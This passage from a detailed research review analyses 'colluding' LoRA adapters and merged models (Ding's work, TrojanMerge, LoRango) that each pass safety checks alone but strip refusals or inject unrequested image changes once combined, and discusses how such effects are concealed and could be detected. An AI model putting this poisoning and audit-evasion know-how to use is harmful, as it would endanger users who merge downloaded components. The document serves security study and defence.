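| Style and mathematics | 60.5% | 7.10 |

Both mismatched merges have a much lower ASR than the colluding pair. Adding the style adapter to the coding adapter changes the ASR by only 0.4 points. If we treat HarmBench as 300 requests, the standard error of a 16 percent rate is roughly 2 points, before any variation from training. The mismatched merges also keep an FRR between 1.4 and 1.7 percent, close to the unmodified model's 1.3, so the model has not started to refuse more.

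Oddly, the mathematics adapter lowers the ASR from 16.0 to 4.3 percent, which is too large a change to attribute to the choice of requests. It apparently repairs the damage that the coding adapter did, while the style adapter does not, even though both adapters strengthen refusal when used alone. Ding treats both merges simply as evidence that refusals survive, which is correct but does not explain the difference.

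The coding adapter is also an awkward control, because it nearly triples the model's ASR on its own and so looks much worse than either colluding adapter. A reviewer who tested all three separately and rejected the one with the highest ASR would reject the coding adapter and accept the colluding pair.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the coding adapter used as a control itself weakened refusal. A coding adapter that left refusal intact would have given a cleaner baseline of about 5.6 percent, making any rise after merging easy to see. Testing several benign adapters for different tasks would have been better still. With only one, the experiment can't show how often a colluding adapter might accidentally remove refusals when merged with an unrelated adapter that happens to resemble its partner.

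Another useful control would be an honest style adapter merged with an honest mathematics adapter, trained on the same harmless material as the colluding ones. It would show directly how much of the effect comes from combining those two skills. The available figures suggest that the answer is very little. Even if two honest adapters each did as much damage as the coding adapter, and the damage simply added, the ASR would reach only

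5.6 + 10.4 + 10.4 = 26.4 percent

which is less than half of what the colluding pair produced.

Ding also did not mix members of different colluding sets. Suppose an attacker makes two pairs, each with a style adapter and a mathematics adapter, and a user merges the style adapter from the first pair with the mathematics adapter from the second. If this also removes refusals, the adapters are more like interchangeable parts than matched pairs, and a platform could test every new upload by merging it with one known mathematics adapter. If the model still refuses, the platform would need to find the right partner for each suspicious adapter, which would take far more work.

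*LoRango* (2026), an attack on image generators that also needs two adapters to activate, includes this test, and the hidden behaviour rarely appeared in mismatched pairs. An attacker can therefore make pairs this selective in at least one kind of model. The result doesn't show whether Ding's pairs are equally selective, because *LoRango* builds its adapters differently, with a design meant to respond to one particular partner.

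The results for the mismatched merges are also limited because Ding's control is a static test, in which the prompts are fixed in advance and nobody adapts them to the model. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), a study of how merged models hold up against jailbreaks, criticises several earlier studies of safe merging for relying on such tests. A mismatched merge could refuse every plainly worded request and still have become easier to jailbreak, and the table would not show it. "Refusals survive" is therefore safer to read as "refusals of these requests survive". The claim about the matched pair is unaffected, because that pair fails on plain requests.

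### Sets of three and four

Ding then varied the number of adapters in the colluding set, again with Llama3-8B and the HarmBench requests.

| Adapters in the set | Average ASR with one adapter alone | ASR with the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (openly harmful) | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 65.1% |

The largest difference is between the first two rows. Splitting the effect between two adapters hid it from tests of each one alone without weakening the attack. The pair's ASR is 8 points above the openly harmful adapter's. With a few hundred requests, that is about the smallest gap distinguishable from chance, so it is safest to conclude that the pair and the openly harmful adapter do similar damage.

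The averages show that every adapter was safer alone than the unmodified model. An ASR can't be negative, so if four adapters average 0.5 percent, none can be much above 2 percent. The same reasoning applies to the set of three.

Ding describes the falling average as a dilution of the harmful content across more adapters. But the numbers are too small to support much interpretation, since the difference between 1.3 and 0.5 percent on a list of a few hundred requests is two or three replies. The level of harm with the whole set also doesn't clearly differ between three adapters and four. Ding doesn't claim any particular advantage beyond three and doesn't recommend larger sets, since users become less likely to assemble the complete set as it grows.

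More importantly, the results for larger sets don't show whether every pair within a set of three is safe, as the "specific to the set" condition requires. They give only the average for single adapters and the figure for the complete set. If two of the three adapters were enough to remove refusals, the set would be a colluding pair plus an unnecessary third adapter. The difference matters to a defender who can test every pair on a platform but not every triple, because testing pairs would catch a colluding pair but miss a set that needs all three adapters.

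### Other models and other researchers

The experiments used Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, which all date from 2024 and are small even for open models. They are a sensible choice for a first demonstration because people do customise models of this size with adapters, and three models from three developers are better evidence than one. But the experiments don't show whether colluding adapters would work in a much larger model, or in one with newer and more thorough safety training. A larger model's extra weights might make it easier for an attacker to hide an effect, while stronger training might make refusals harder to remove without visible damage.

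The AdvBench result holds for all three models, but Ding tested the merges with the coding adapter and the larger sets only on Llama3-8B. The claim that only the colluding pair causes the harm therefore rests on one model, one non-colluding adapter and two merges. For both Llama3-8B-only experiments, Ding reports a single figure for each configuration and does not show how much it would vary if the same adapters were retrained with different random seeds. The jump to 60.5 percent would almost certainly recur, but smaller differences, such as the mathematics adapter's repair of the coding adapter, might not.

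Ding also examined how the model behaves between its unmodified state and the full merge, and ran two existing scanners on the adapters' weights. These tests concern how the effect arises and who could detect it, and are not a second demonstration of the effect.

No independent replication had turned up by early October 2026. Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in a database of language model weaknesses, lists the same three models and says the findings are as reported by the paper and not independently verified. The entry has an internal reference number, not one from CVE, the official public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and it doesn't confirm the findings. *LoRango*, which appeared in September 2026, cites Ding's work as a preprint, with no journal or conference listed.

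Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments would probably have to train new adapters, because Ding worked offline and put none of the colluding adapters in public repositories. That was responsible, since a working pair would be dangerous to anyone who downloaded it unawares. A replication by a second group, with several non-colluding control adapters and a larger model, would do more to settle the remaining doubts than further tests on the same pairs.

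The closest thing to outside support is *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, which appeared a month after Ding's preprint. In it, Li and colleagues report a similar failure in whole fine-tuned models. They write that no earlier work had explored whether an attacker could design models to fail this way, so they apparently reached the idea without knowing of Ding's results. That makes it less likely that either result is a fluke of one person's code. But Li and colleagues did not test Ding's adapters, so their work can't confirm the figures for Llama3-8B or the claim that only the right partner removes its refusals.

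## The same failure in merged models and image generators

Li and colleagues reproduced the failure seen in Ding's adapters in whole fine-tuned language models, using a method they call TrojanMerge. *LoRango* reports it in image generators, with pairs of adapters. Both studies built their models or adapters differently from Ding, and each includes a control that Ding's experiments lack.

### Whole language models

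People can merge whole fine-tuned models much as they merge adapters, as long as the models descend from the same pretrained model. Li and colleagues took one safety-trained chat model and one instruction-tuned model, such as Tulu 2 or OpenChat 3.5, from each of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. TrojanMerge changes some weights in both models so that each should keep refusing harmful requests, while the two changes together weaken refusal in the merged model. The paper counts nine models, but three of these are the pretrained models the others descend from, so the evidence comes from six altered models and three merged pairs.

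Li and colleagues tested the models on the 520 requests in AdvBench. They built the alterations with harmful requests from a different public list, JailbreakBench. Their test requests are therefore better separated from the requests used to build the alterations than in Ding's AdvBench test, although such lists cover many of the same subjects. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered harmfully when the merging method was plain averaging or a close variant.

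| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| First model, altered | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second model, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Second model, altered | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Both originals merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Both altered models merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The merged original models provide a control that Ding's study lacks, because they have the same skills as the harmful pair but were not altered. They were about as safe as the separate models, so merging alone did not cause the failure. Within each model family, the share of requests that got harmful answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher for the altered pair than for the original pair. The paper's introduction describes a rise from 1.9 to 85.4 percent, but the first figure is for Llama 2 and the second is for Mistral.

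Part of the harm was already visible before merging, especially in Llama 2. If each alteration carried its full effect into the merged model and the effects simply added, the merged Llama 2 model would answer

1.9 + (26.3 − 3.1) + (29.0 − 8.1) = 46.0 percent

of the requests harmfully. The measured figure was 71.9 percent. The same sum gives 26.6 percent for Llama 3 and 26.4 percent for Mistral, far below the measured 81.0 and 85.4. Even these sums are generous, because an equal average keeps only half of each alteration. Most of the harm in Llama 3 and Mistral therefore appeared only on merging, while Llama 2 is a less clear case.

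Li and colleagues do not name the judge that decided which answers were harmful, so their percentages can't be compared with Ding's. A lenient judge could also have inflated all of them. The difference between original and altered pairs is more reliable, provided that the same judge scored both.

### Whether the altered models look safe

Three of the six altered models were about as safe as the originals, but the other three became much less safe. The first Llama 2 model went from about 16 harmful answers in 520 to about 137, and the first Llama 3 model from about 5 to about 121, increases far too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals, and give the second Mistral model as an example.

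The alterations also made every model less capable:

| Altered model | Change in harmful answers | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, first | +23.2 points | 46.8 to 39.2 | 12.76 to 13.53 |
| Llama 2, second | +20.9 points | 51.7 to 41.5 | 10.30 to 10.92 |
| Llama 3, first | +22.3 points | 65.6 to 57.1 | 15.76 to 17.94 |
| Llama 3, second | +1.2 points | 65.0 to 59.7 | 15.51 to 18.18 |
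| Mistral, first | −1.9 points | 64.1 to 48.1 | 12.19 to 13.22 |
| Mistral, second | +4.3 points | 64.1 to 49.7 | 9.76 to 11.02 |

Li and colleagues call this loss minimal, which is hard to accept. MMLU questions have four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25. The first Mistral model lost 16 points, or about 41 percent of its margin above guessing. Ding's adapters changed the MMLU score by at most 1.3 points.

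The alteration is hardest to detect with a refusal test in the two Mistral models, partly because the originals already answered nearly a quarter of the requests harmfully, but these models lost the most on MMLU. The second Llama 3 model is the most convincing of the six, with few harmful answers before or after the alteration, but its MMLU score fell by 5.3 points and its perplexity rose by 17 percent, the largest relative rise in the table. A reviewer who could compare these models with the originals would have reason to question every one of them.

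An attacker could present the altered model as a new fine-tune without supplying the original. The reviewer would then have to judge it against a general standard, but ordinary fine-tuned models differ widely. A limit of 30 percent harmful answers on AdvBench would admit all six altered models. A limit of 20 percent would reject five of them, but it would also reject both original Mistral models.

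### Other merging methods and weights

TrojanMerge also worked with three more elaborate merging methods. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that each altered pair answered harmfully.

| Merging method | Llama 2 pair | Llama 3 pair | Mistral pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |
| DARE | 76.9% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| TIES | 66.0% | 88.1% | 83.1% |
| KnOTS | 60.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

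Even the lowest figure, 60.6 percent, is high. However, where Li and colleagues do not state the merging settings, they chose the most harmful ones, so the table is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would get. They also give no figures for the original pairs under DARE, TIES or KnOTS, although these methods might also affect refusal in unaltered models.

The harmful response rate depends heavily on the merge settings. When DARE deleted 80 percent of each model's changes, the Llama 3 pair answered only 14.2 percent of the requests harmfully, but the Mistral pair stayed above 63 percent at every deletion rate. When TIES kept only the largest 10 percent of the changes, the Llama 3 pair answered 56.0 percent harmfully, and the rate rose to 88.1 percent when TIES kept the largest half.

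Unequal weights also weaken the attack, but only when they are very unequal. With a 60 to 40 split, the Mistral pair still answered 84.8 percent of the requests harmfully. With a 90 to 10 split, the figure fell to 46.9 percent, which is still about twice the rate for the merged original models. A 100 to 0 split would leave only one altered model, which answers about a quarter of the requests harmfully.

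Lowering the overall weight on both models' changes had a larger effect, and the attack worked best at full weight. At a weight of 0.4, the Llama 3 pair answered 20.0 percent of the requests harmfully, and this rate rose steeply at a weight of around 0.6. Using a low weight as a defence would also remove much of the training that taught the models to follow instructions and refuse, because the merge starts from a pretrained model without safety training. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from a model that no longer follows requests properly. Li and colleagues do not report MMLU or perplexity at these lower weights, which would help to show whether this happened.

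The most important missing test is a merge of one altered model with one original. If the altered Llama 2 chat model also damaged refusal when merged with an ordinary model, a platform could catch it with one standard trial merge. Li and colleagues designed the two alterations to work together, which makes such damage less likely but does not rule it out. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since altered only one model and merged it with ordinary models. The merged models gave harmful answers to about 86 to 96 percent of requests, but only when the prompt contained an input trigger.

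### Pairs of adapters for image generators

Combining adapters is especially common in image generation, where a user might load one for a character and another for a painting style. The models in *LoRango* are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Most of the tests used two widely adopted models, Stable Diffusion v1.5 (SD v1.5) and its larger successor SDXL.

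In each pair, one adapter leaves a faint signal in the model's internal activity, and the other does little beyond its advertised job unless that signal is present. The prompt contains no trigger. The models don't refuse requests, so the "unsafe together" condition is measured instead by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of pictures showing a change that the attacker chose and the user did not request.

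| Adapters loaded | ASR on SDXL | ASR on SD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Either ordinary adapter alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First colluding adapter alone | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Second colluding adapter alone | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Matched pair | 98.7% | 97.9% |

Each figure comes from 3,000 images, so the small rates for single adapters are real. A rate of 2.8 percent means that about 84 images showed the attacker's change, compared with none for the ordinary adapters. A reviewer who generated 50 images with that adapter would have about a three in four chance of seeing at least one, but could easily mistake it for an ordinary bad result.

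The researchers tried four kinds of change: to the subject of the picture, its style, the material of an object and the structure of the scene. For each kind, matched pairs succeeded in 98 to 100 out of 100 cases. An unrequested style is more a nuisance than a danger, so a further test of 24,000 images covered nudity, violence, horror, gore, deformity and self-harm. Of the 24 combinations of change and category, 17 reached an ASR of at least 80 percent. *LoRango* gives no figures for single adapters in these categories, so its evidence that the adapters are harmless alone comes mainly from the milder changes.

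### Mismatched pairs and extra adapters

*LoRango* fills a gap in Ding's evidence by testing mismatched pairs. The researchers made four pairs of adapters and combined the first adapter of each with the second adapter of every other pair, which gives 12 mismatched combinations. With 100 images for each combination, the attacker's change appeared in 6 of 1,200 images, or 0.50 percent. Five of those six involved the same second adapter. In the matched pairs, 93 to 99 percent of the images moved measurably towards the attacker's target.

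A second set of eight pairs was even more selective. None of its 5,600 mismatched cases showed the change, and every image from a matched pair moved towards the target. But each adapter alone altered the image more than in the set of four pairs. The researchers compared each adapter's images with those from the ordinary adapter it was built on, using the same prompt and starting noise. The average squared difference between pixels was 0.004 to 0.012 in the set of eight pairs, compared with 0.002 to 0.006 in the set of four. The researchers therefore chose four pairs as their main design.

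These results mean a platform could merge a suspicious image adapter with a colluding adapter from the wrong pair and almost never see a problem. They do not cover merging a colluding adapter with an ordinary one, which is the case Ding tested.

The definition of collusion leaves open whether harm persists when a user adds unrelated adapters to a complete set. Another experiment showed that it does in SDXL. The matched pairs had an ASR of 94 to 100 percent with one extra adapter and 87 to 99 percent with four. The style pair's ASR fell the most, from 98 percent with no extra adapters to 87 percent with four. Loading several adapters at once therefore gives a user little protection, at least in this kind of model.

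The pairs also worked without retraining on RealVisXL, a compatible model, with an ASR of 95 to 100 percent. However, the style change there was only about half as strong, measured by how closely the picture matched a description of the target. Changes to image size, adapter strength, the number of noise-removal steps and how strongly the prompt guided the picture left the ASR between 81 and 99 percent.

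### Small samples and a machine judge

SD v1.5 and SDXL are fairly old designs. *LoRango* also tested two newer models, SD3 and FLUX.1-schnell, but with only 20 images each. The attack succeeded in 19 images on SD3 and 16 on FLUX. With so few images, the true success rate on FLUX could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. *LoRango* gives no results for single adapters or mismatched pairs on these newer models, so the tests show that a pair can activate there but not that its adapters stay inactive when used alone or mismatched.

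*LoRango* used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, to judge whether an image showed the attacker's change, and it reports no check of the model's judgments against human ones. Automatic image judges can be unreliable. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three automatic safety checkers agreed with human labels on 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 percent of 400 generated images. *RISE* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 582 images that people had labelled for explicit sexual content. The model's F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge, ranged from 0.37 to 0.75 depending on the threshold for calling an image explicit.

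Errors of this kind can't plausibly explain the main result, because the same judge found the attacker's change in nearly every image from a matched pair and in none from the ordinary adapters. The errors matter more for the test of unsafe content, where many of the results were close to 80 percent and there was no comparison with single adapters.

### Comparison with the language-model adapters

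| | Colluding LoRA | TrojanMerge | *LoRango* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Adapters for a language model | Whole fine-tuned language models | Adapters for an image generator |
| Harm | Answers to harmful requests | Answers to harmful requests | Changes to the picture that the user did not request |
| Safe alone? | Yes | Three of six altered models stay close to their originals | Nearly; 2.8 to 4.6 percent ASR |
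| Unsafe together? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a different measure of harm |
| Specific to the set? | Yes, in two merges with one ordinary adapter | Not tested | Yes, in mismatched colluding pairs |

All three studies got a large effect from ordinary prompts, without an input trigger, and in all three the parts still did at least some of what they were advertised to do. Their results agree most strongly on the "unsafe together" condition. Ding and Li and colleagues both found that models began to answer most of a list of harmful requests after a merge, even though they had built the parts in different ways and used different model families or versions. *LoRango* supports the broader point that two adapters can together produce an effect that neither produces alone, but it can't confirm that such an effect removes refusals, because its models didn't refuse requests before the adapters were combined.

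Ding's adapters remain the best example of parts that are safe alone. Each one made Llama3-8B refuse more often on HarmBench, whereas half of the models altered by TrojanMerge refused much less often on AdvBench. The difference may come from the method or from using whole models instead of adapters, and no study has compared the two under the same method, so these results do not show that whole models are harder to disguise.

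*LoRango* has by far the best evidence for the "specific to the set" condition. It tested 68 mismatched combinations across its two sets, while Ding tested two. Ding merged colluding adapters with an ordinary adapter, and *LoRango* merged them with colluding adapters from other pairs. A full test would include both kinds of merge in the same model.

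## How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Merging two adapters adds their weight changes exactly, but their effects on behaviour need not add up. Colluding adapters could remove refusal in two ways. Each might use up part of a safety margin that can absorb one of them but not both. Or each might supply one factor of a product that is zero unless both are present. Ordinary refusal tests give the same results in both cases, but a defender has a much better chance of noticing a single bad adapter in the first case.

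### Why effects need not add

Within one weight matrix, the adapters' effects add. But a model has many matrices in sequence, and a change to an early one alters the input to every later one. Suppose a tiny model doubles its input and then triples the result, so an input of 1 becomes 6. One adapter raises the first multiplier from 2 to 3, which alone gives 9. Another raises the second from 3 to 4, which alone gives 8. Adding these gains of 3 and 2 to the original 6 would give 11, but the two adapters together give 3 × 4 = 12. The extra 1 arises because the second adapter amplifies the first adapter's change.

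Real models also apply nonlinear functions between matrix multiplications, for instance to shrink negative numbers almost to zero, so the effects of two adapters can interact in more ways.

Adapters that were not built to collude can also combine badly. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four adapters that had each passed an audit cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 70.7 to 60.3 percent. That drop might just be the sum of several small losses. More strangely, when the researchers searched for the best weight for each adapter, the best weight for the mathematics adapter on a sample of GSM8K problems was −0.5. The merged model was better at mathematics with half of the mathematics adapter subtracted, so an adapter's label is a poor guide to its effect in a merge.

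Developers can also train adapters to combine without interfering with each other. *Palette* (2026) describes adapters that relax refusal in particular subject areas for authorised users. The training keeps each adapter's effect close to zero outside its own area, so users can add several together without training a new adapter for every combination. When one adapter has almost no effect on a request, a second adapter has little to interact with.

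### The interaction contrast

The interaction contrast measures how far two effects depart from simple addition. For any measured quantity y,

contrast = y(both) − y(first alone) − y(second alone) + y(neither)

In the tiny model, the contrast is 12 − 9 − 8 + 6 = 1. It would be zero if the effects simply added. *LoRango* defines the contrast for both the finished image and the model's internal activity. It uses the same prompt and starting noise in all four runs so that chance differences don't affect the contrast.

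The published attack success rates (ASRs) give large contrasts. The language-model figures below use HarmBench and its classifier.

| Model | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, Ding | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% | 44.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ding | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% | 65.6 points |
| Llama3-8B, Ding | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% | 63.6 points |
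| SDXL, *LoRango* | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 98.7% | 92.5 points |

For Ding's two merges with an ordinary coding adapter, the contrasts are only 5.1 and −7.7 points.

A large contrast in ASR does not show that anything unusual happens inside the model, because the contrast depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model answers 1 percent of harmful requests, and either of two adapters alone raises this to 10 percent. Each adapter then raises the odds of an answer from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If each still multiplies the odds by 11 when the other is present, the odds with both are 121:99, which is 55 percent. The contrast in ASR is then 55 − 10 − 10 + 1 = 36 points, even though the effects add exactly on a log-odds scale. To learn how two adapters interact, a researcher has to measure something that comes before the model's choice to refuse or answer.

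### A threshold

One such quantity is the refusal margin, meaning how far a model's tendency to refuse a request exceeds its tendency to answer. The model refuses when the margin is positive and answers when it is negative. Suppose the base model has a margin of 1.0 on some harmful request, and each adapter takes away 0.6. The margin is 0.4 with either adapter and −0.2 with both, so the model refuses until both are present. The contrast of the margins is

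−0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 0

The adapters' effects on the margin simply add up. Behaviour jumps only because the model switches from refusing to answering when the margin crosses a threshold.

### A product

In the other account, the mechanism that suppresses refusal has strength u × v, where u is 1 if the first adapter is present and 0 otherwise, and v is the same for the second. The strength is therefore 0 with no adapter or only one, and 1 with both.

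| Adapters | Threshold: refusal margin | Threshold: harmful answer | Product: strength | Product: harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The behaviour is the same in both accounts. In the product account, however, each adapter alone leaves the refusal margin unchanged, and the contrast is already 1 in the mechanism, before the model chooses a reply.

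Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, contain many multiplications of this sort. In attention, the model decides how much one word should draw on another by computing a query from the first word and a key from the second, both of which are lists of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a score. If one adapter changes the query q by an amount a, and another changes the key k by an amount b, the new score is

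(q + a)·(k + b) = q·k + a·k + q·b + a·b

The last term, a·b, exists only when both adapters are present, and it equals the interaction contrast. It can be large even when neither adapter has any effect alone. For example, if q and k are both [1 0] and a and b are both [0 1], the score is 1 with neither adapter, 1 with either one alone, and [1 1]·[1 1] = 2 with both.

Ding's adapters change the query weights, the key weights and two other sets of attention weights, so the merged model must contain cross terms of this kind, though they may be too small to matter.

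Gated layers also multiply values that depend on their input. Each layer computes two lists of numbers from the same input, applies a nonlinear function to one list to get the gates, and multiplies each number in the other list by its gate. If one adapter raises a gate from near zero and another adds a signal to the number that gate multiplies, the signal gets through only when both adapters are present. All three of Ding's base models have gated layers. The adapters don't change the weights of these layers, but they can change the layers' input through attention, so their effects can still combine there.

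*LoRango* uses gated layers deliberately. One adapter's faint signal shifts a gate, and the other adapter adds two opposing responses that roughly cancel while the gate is at its usual level. When the researchers removed the part of the design that cancels effects on the finished image, the pair still worked in 97 percent of cases, but single adapters changed the image far more. The average squared pixel difference rose from 0.005 to 0.071. The mechanism that activates the pair is therefore partly separate from the one that conceals each adapter's effect.

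### What each account predicts

A model should be easier to jailbreak if an adapter has already used up part of its refusal margin. Suppose a jailbreak prompt lowers the margin by 0.5. The base model's margin falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so it still refuses. With one adapter from the threshold example, the margin falls from 0.4 to −0.1, and the model answers. In the product account, a single adapter leaves the margin at 1.0, so the same jailbreak fails, as it does on the base model.

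If the adapters' reductions in the margin add up, an attacker can't avoid this weakness entirely. In a pair that must lower the margin by 1.2, at least one adapter has to lower it by 0.6 or more alone. A larger set can divide the reduction further. If four adapters share it equally, each lowers the margin by 0.3, and the jailbreak still leaves a margin of 0.2.

The result of such a test can depend on which jailbreak prompts are used. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that slight random changes to a model's weights made many jailbreak prompts aimed at that model much less effective. A prompt tuned to the base model could therefore fail once an adapter is attached, even if the adapter has lowered the refusal margin.

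The accounts also differ on merges between members of different colluding sets. If every adapter lowers the same margin by 0.6, any two can remove refusals together, including two adapters not designed to collude that happen to lower it by that much. Under the product account, the two adapters' factors must match. If an attacker gave each pair its own factors, mixed pairs would have no effect. If all the pairs shared the same two factors, a mixed pair would work as long as it had one adapter of each kind. A successful mixed merge would therefore be consistent with both accounts, but a failed one would be hard to reconcile with a simple shared threshold.

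Changing the merging weights distinguishes the threshold example from the product example only in certain cases. In the threshold example, weights s1 and s2 give a margin of 1 − 0.6(s1 + s2). In the product example, the strength is s1 × s2, and the table is based on the assumption that the model starts to answer when the strength exceeds 0.5.

| Weights | Threshold: margin | Threshold: behaviour | Product: strength | Product: behaviour |
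|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.2 | Answers | 1 | Answers |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | Refuses | 0.25 | Refuses |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | −0.2 | Answers | 0.75 | Answers |
| 2 and 0 | −0.2 | Answers | 0 | Refuses |

Lowering both weights together makes the harm disappear quite suddenly in both accounts, at about 0.83 in the threshold account and 0.71 in the product account. The most informative test is the last row, a single adapter at double strength. This test would also need to check that the replies still make sense, since doubling an adapter's intended strength can damage the model in other ways.

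### Safety basins

The threshold account has a good deal of indirect support from research on how safety changes as a model's weights move. Peng and colleagues shifted the weights of four safety-trained models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in random directions and measured how many of 80 AdvBench requests the models stopped refusing. Each model stayed safe within a certain distance of its original weights, which they called a safety basin, and beyond it lost its refusals almost at once, while general ability declined gradually. They detected refusals with a keyword search, but they report that the models still wrote fluently where the ASR was high.

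*AsFT* (2025) defines the basin along two directions at once, which closely resembles a merge of two adapters. If d1 and d2 are random directions and S is a measure such as the ASR, the basin consists of all the pairs of distances (α, β), within set limits, for which

S(W0 + α·d1 + β·d2) ≤ a chosen limit

If the plot's axes are two adapters' weight changes instead of random directions, collusion means that the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie inside the basin and (1, 1) lies outside. This can happen even if the adapters' effects don't interact. Suppose the basin extends 1.2 units from the base model in every direction, and each adapter moves the weights by 1 unit. If the two moves are at right angles, as unrelated moves in a space of billions of dimensions nearly always are, the combined move is √2, or about 1.41 units, which is outside the basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based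 Sample Selection* (2026) makes a similar point about training, where one large step can leave the basin although many small ones might stay inside.

A model's ASR is a poor indicator of how close the model is to the edge of its basin. The four models that Peng and colleagues tested had ASRs between 0.19 and 2.5 percent on the full AdvBench list, but their basins clearly differed in size. Peng and colleagues also report that larger models have wider basins, which would make this route to collusion harder in larger models, other things being equal.

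However, colluding adapters are trained, not random, and a small weight change in a well-chosen direction can do far more damage than a large random one. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to address this with a mathematical lower limit on how safe Qwen2.5-7B remains after fine-tuning moves its weights a given distance. The limit applies to the fine-tuned model with random noise added to its weights, and it weakens as the distance grows. The basin picture also does not easily explain Ding's control merges. If distance from the base model were what mattered, pairing a colluding adapter with an ordinary coding adapter of similar size should have removed refusals about as well as pairing it with its real partner, but it did not.

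### The loss landscape of a colluding pair

Ding drew a map of this kind for a colluding pair by varying the weights of the two adapters and measuring two losses on harmful requests. The compliance loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to a harmful answer, and the refusal loss is high when it assigns a low probability to a refusal. The base model has a high compliance loss and a low refusal loss. Either adapter alone lowers the compliance loss to a moderate level but leaves the refusal loss close to the base model's. With both adapters, the compliance loss is low and the refusal loss is high.

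It is tempting to read the flat refusal loss as proof that neither adapter affects refusal alone. A simple calculation shows why it isn't. Imagine a model that can give only two replies to a request, a refusal or a harmful answer, and let the margin m be the natural logarithm of the odds of refusing. Each loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of that reply, so

compliance loss = log(1 + e^m), refusal loss = log(1 + e^−m)

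The threshold example, with its margins multiplied by ten to make the model more decisive, then gives the following values:

| Adapters | Margin | Compliance loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| One | 4 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Both | −2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The compliance loss falls from high to middling to low as the adapters are added, while the refusal loss stays near zero until both are present. Ding reports this pattern, and here it comes from margins that add exactly. The refusal loss barely moves at first because a model that is almost certain to refuse can lose a lot of its margin and still be almost certain to refuse.

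In this calculation, the first adapter lowers the compliance loss by about 6 and the second by about 4, so the descent slows as the model approaches the combination. Ding, however, describes the loss falling gradually towards each single adapter and then steeply near the pair. A steadily falling margin can't produce that pattern, so the steep descent may come from some real interaction between the adapters.

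This is only a hint, because it rests on Ding's description of a coloured map, and real models have many more than two possible replies. The map also uses the harmful requests on which Ding trained the adapters. It includes no ordinary adapter for comparison, so it can't rule out that harmless fine-tuning also lowers the compliance loss to a middling level. Ding does not report a more direct test, which would subtract the refusal loss from the compliance loss (in the two-reply model, this gives the margin itself) and compute the contrast of the result.

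The intermediate compliance loss is still the best reason to think that a single colluding adapter differs measurably from a harmless one. If the loss reflects a smaller margin of refusal, jailbreaking the model or applying the adapter at greater strength should reveal the difference.

The HarmBench results complicate this reading, because each adapter alone made Llama3-8B refuse more. Additive margins could still explain the pair's behaviour, but they would imply an odd pattern. The pair's margin on a request would be the sum of the two single-adapter margins minus the base model's. If the model refuses a request with each adapter alone, both single-adapter margins are positive, so the pair could answer it only if the base model's margin were larger than their sum. The pair would answer requests that the base model refused firmly, and refuse those that the base model answered but each single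 adapter refused. Anyone with Ding's results for individual requests could quickly check for this pattern.

### How models represent refusal

A single refusal margin makes most sense if refusal depends on one quantity inside the model, and early work suggested that it does. A model's internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of change in that list. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controlled refusal in the models they studied. According to the summary in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Two adapters that each reduced the state's movement along that direction would fit the threshold account.

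Later studies found a more complicated arrangement. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found groups of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, the three model families that Ding used. Each group forms a cone with up to five dimensions, and any mixture of its basis directions with positive weights strengthens refusal.

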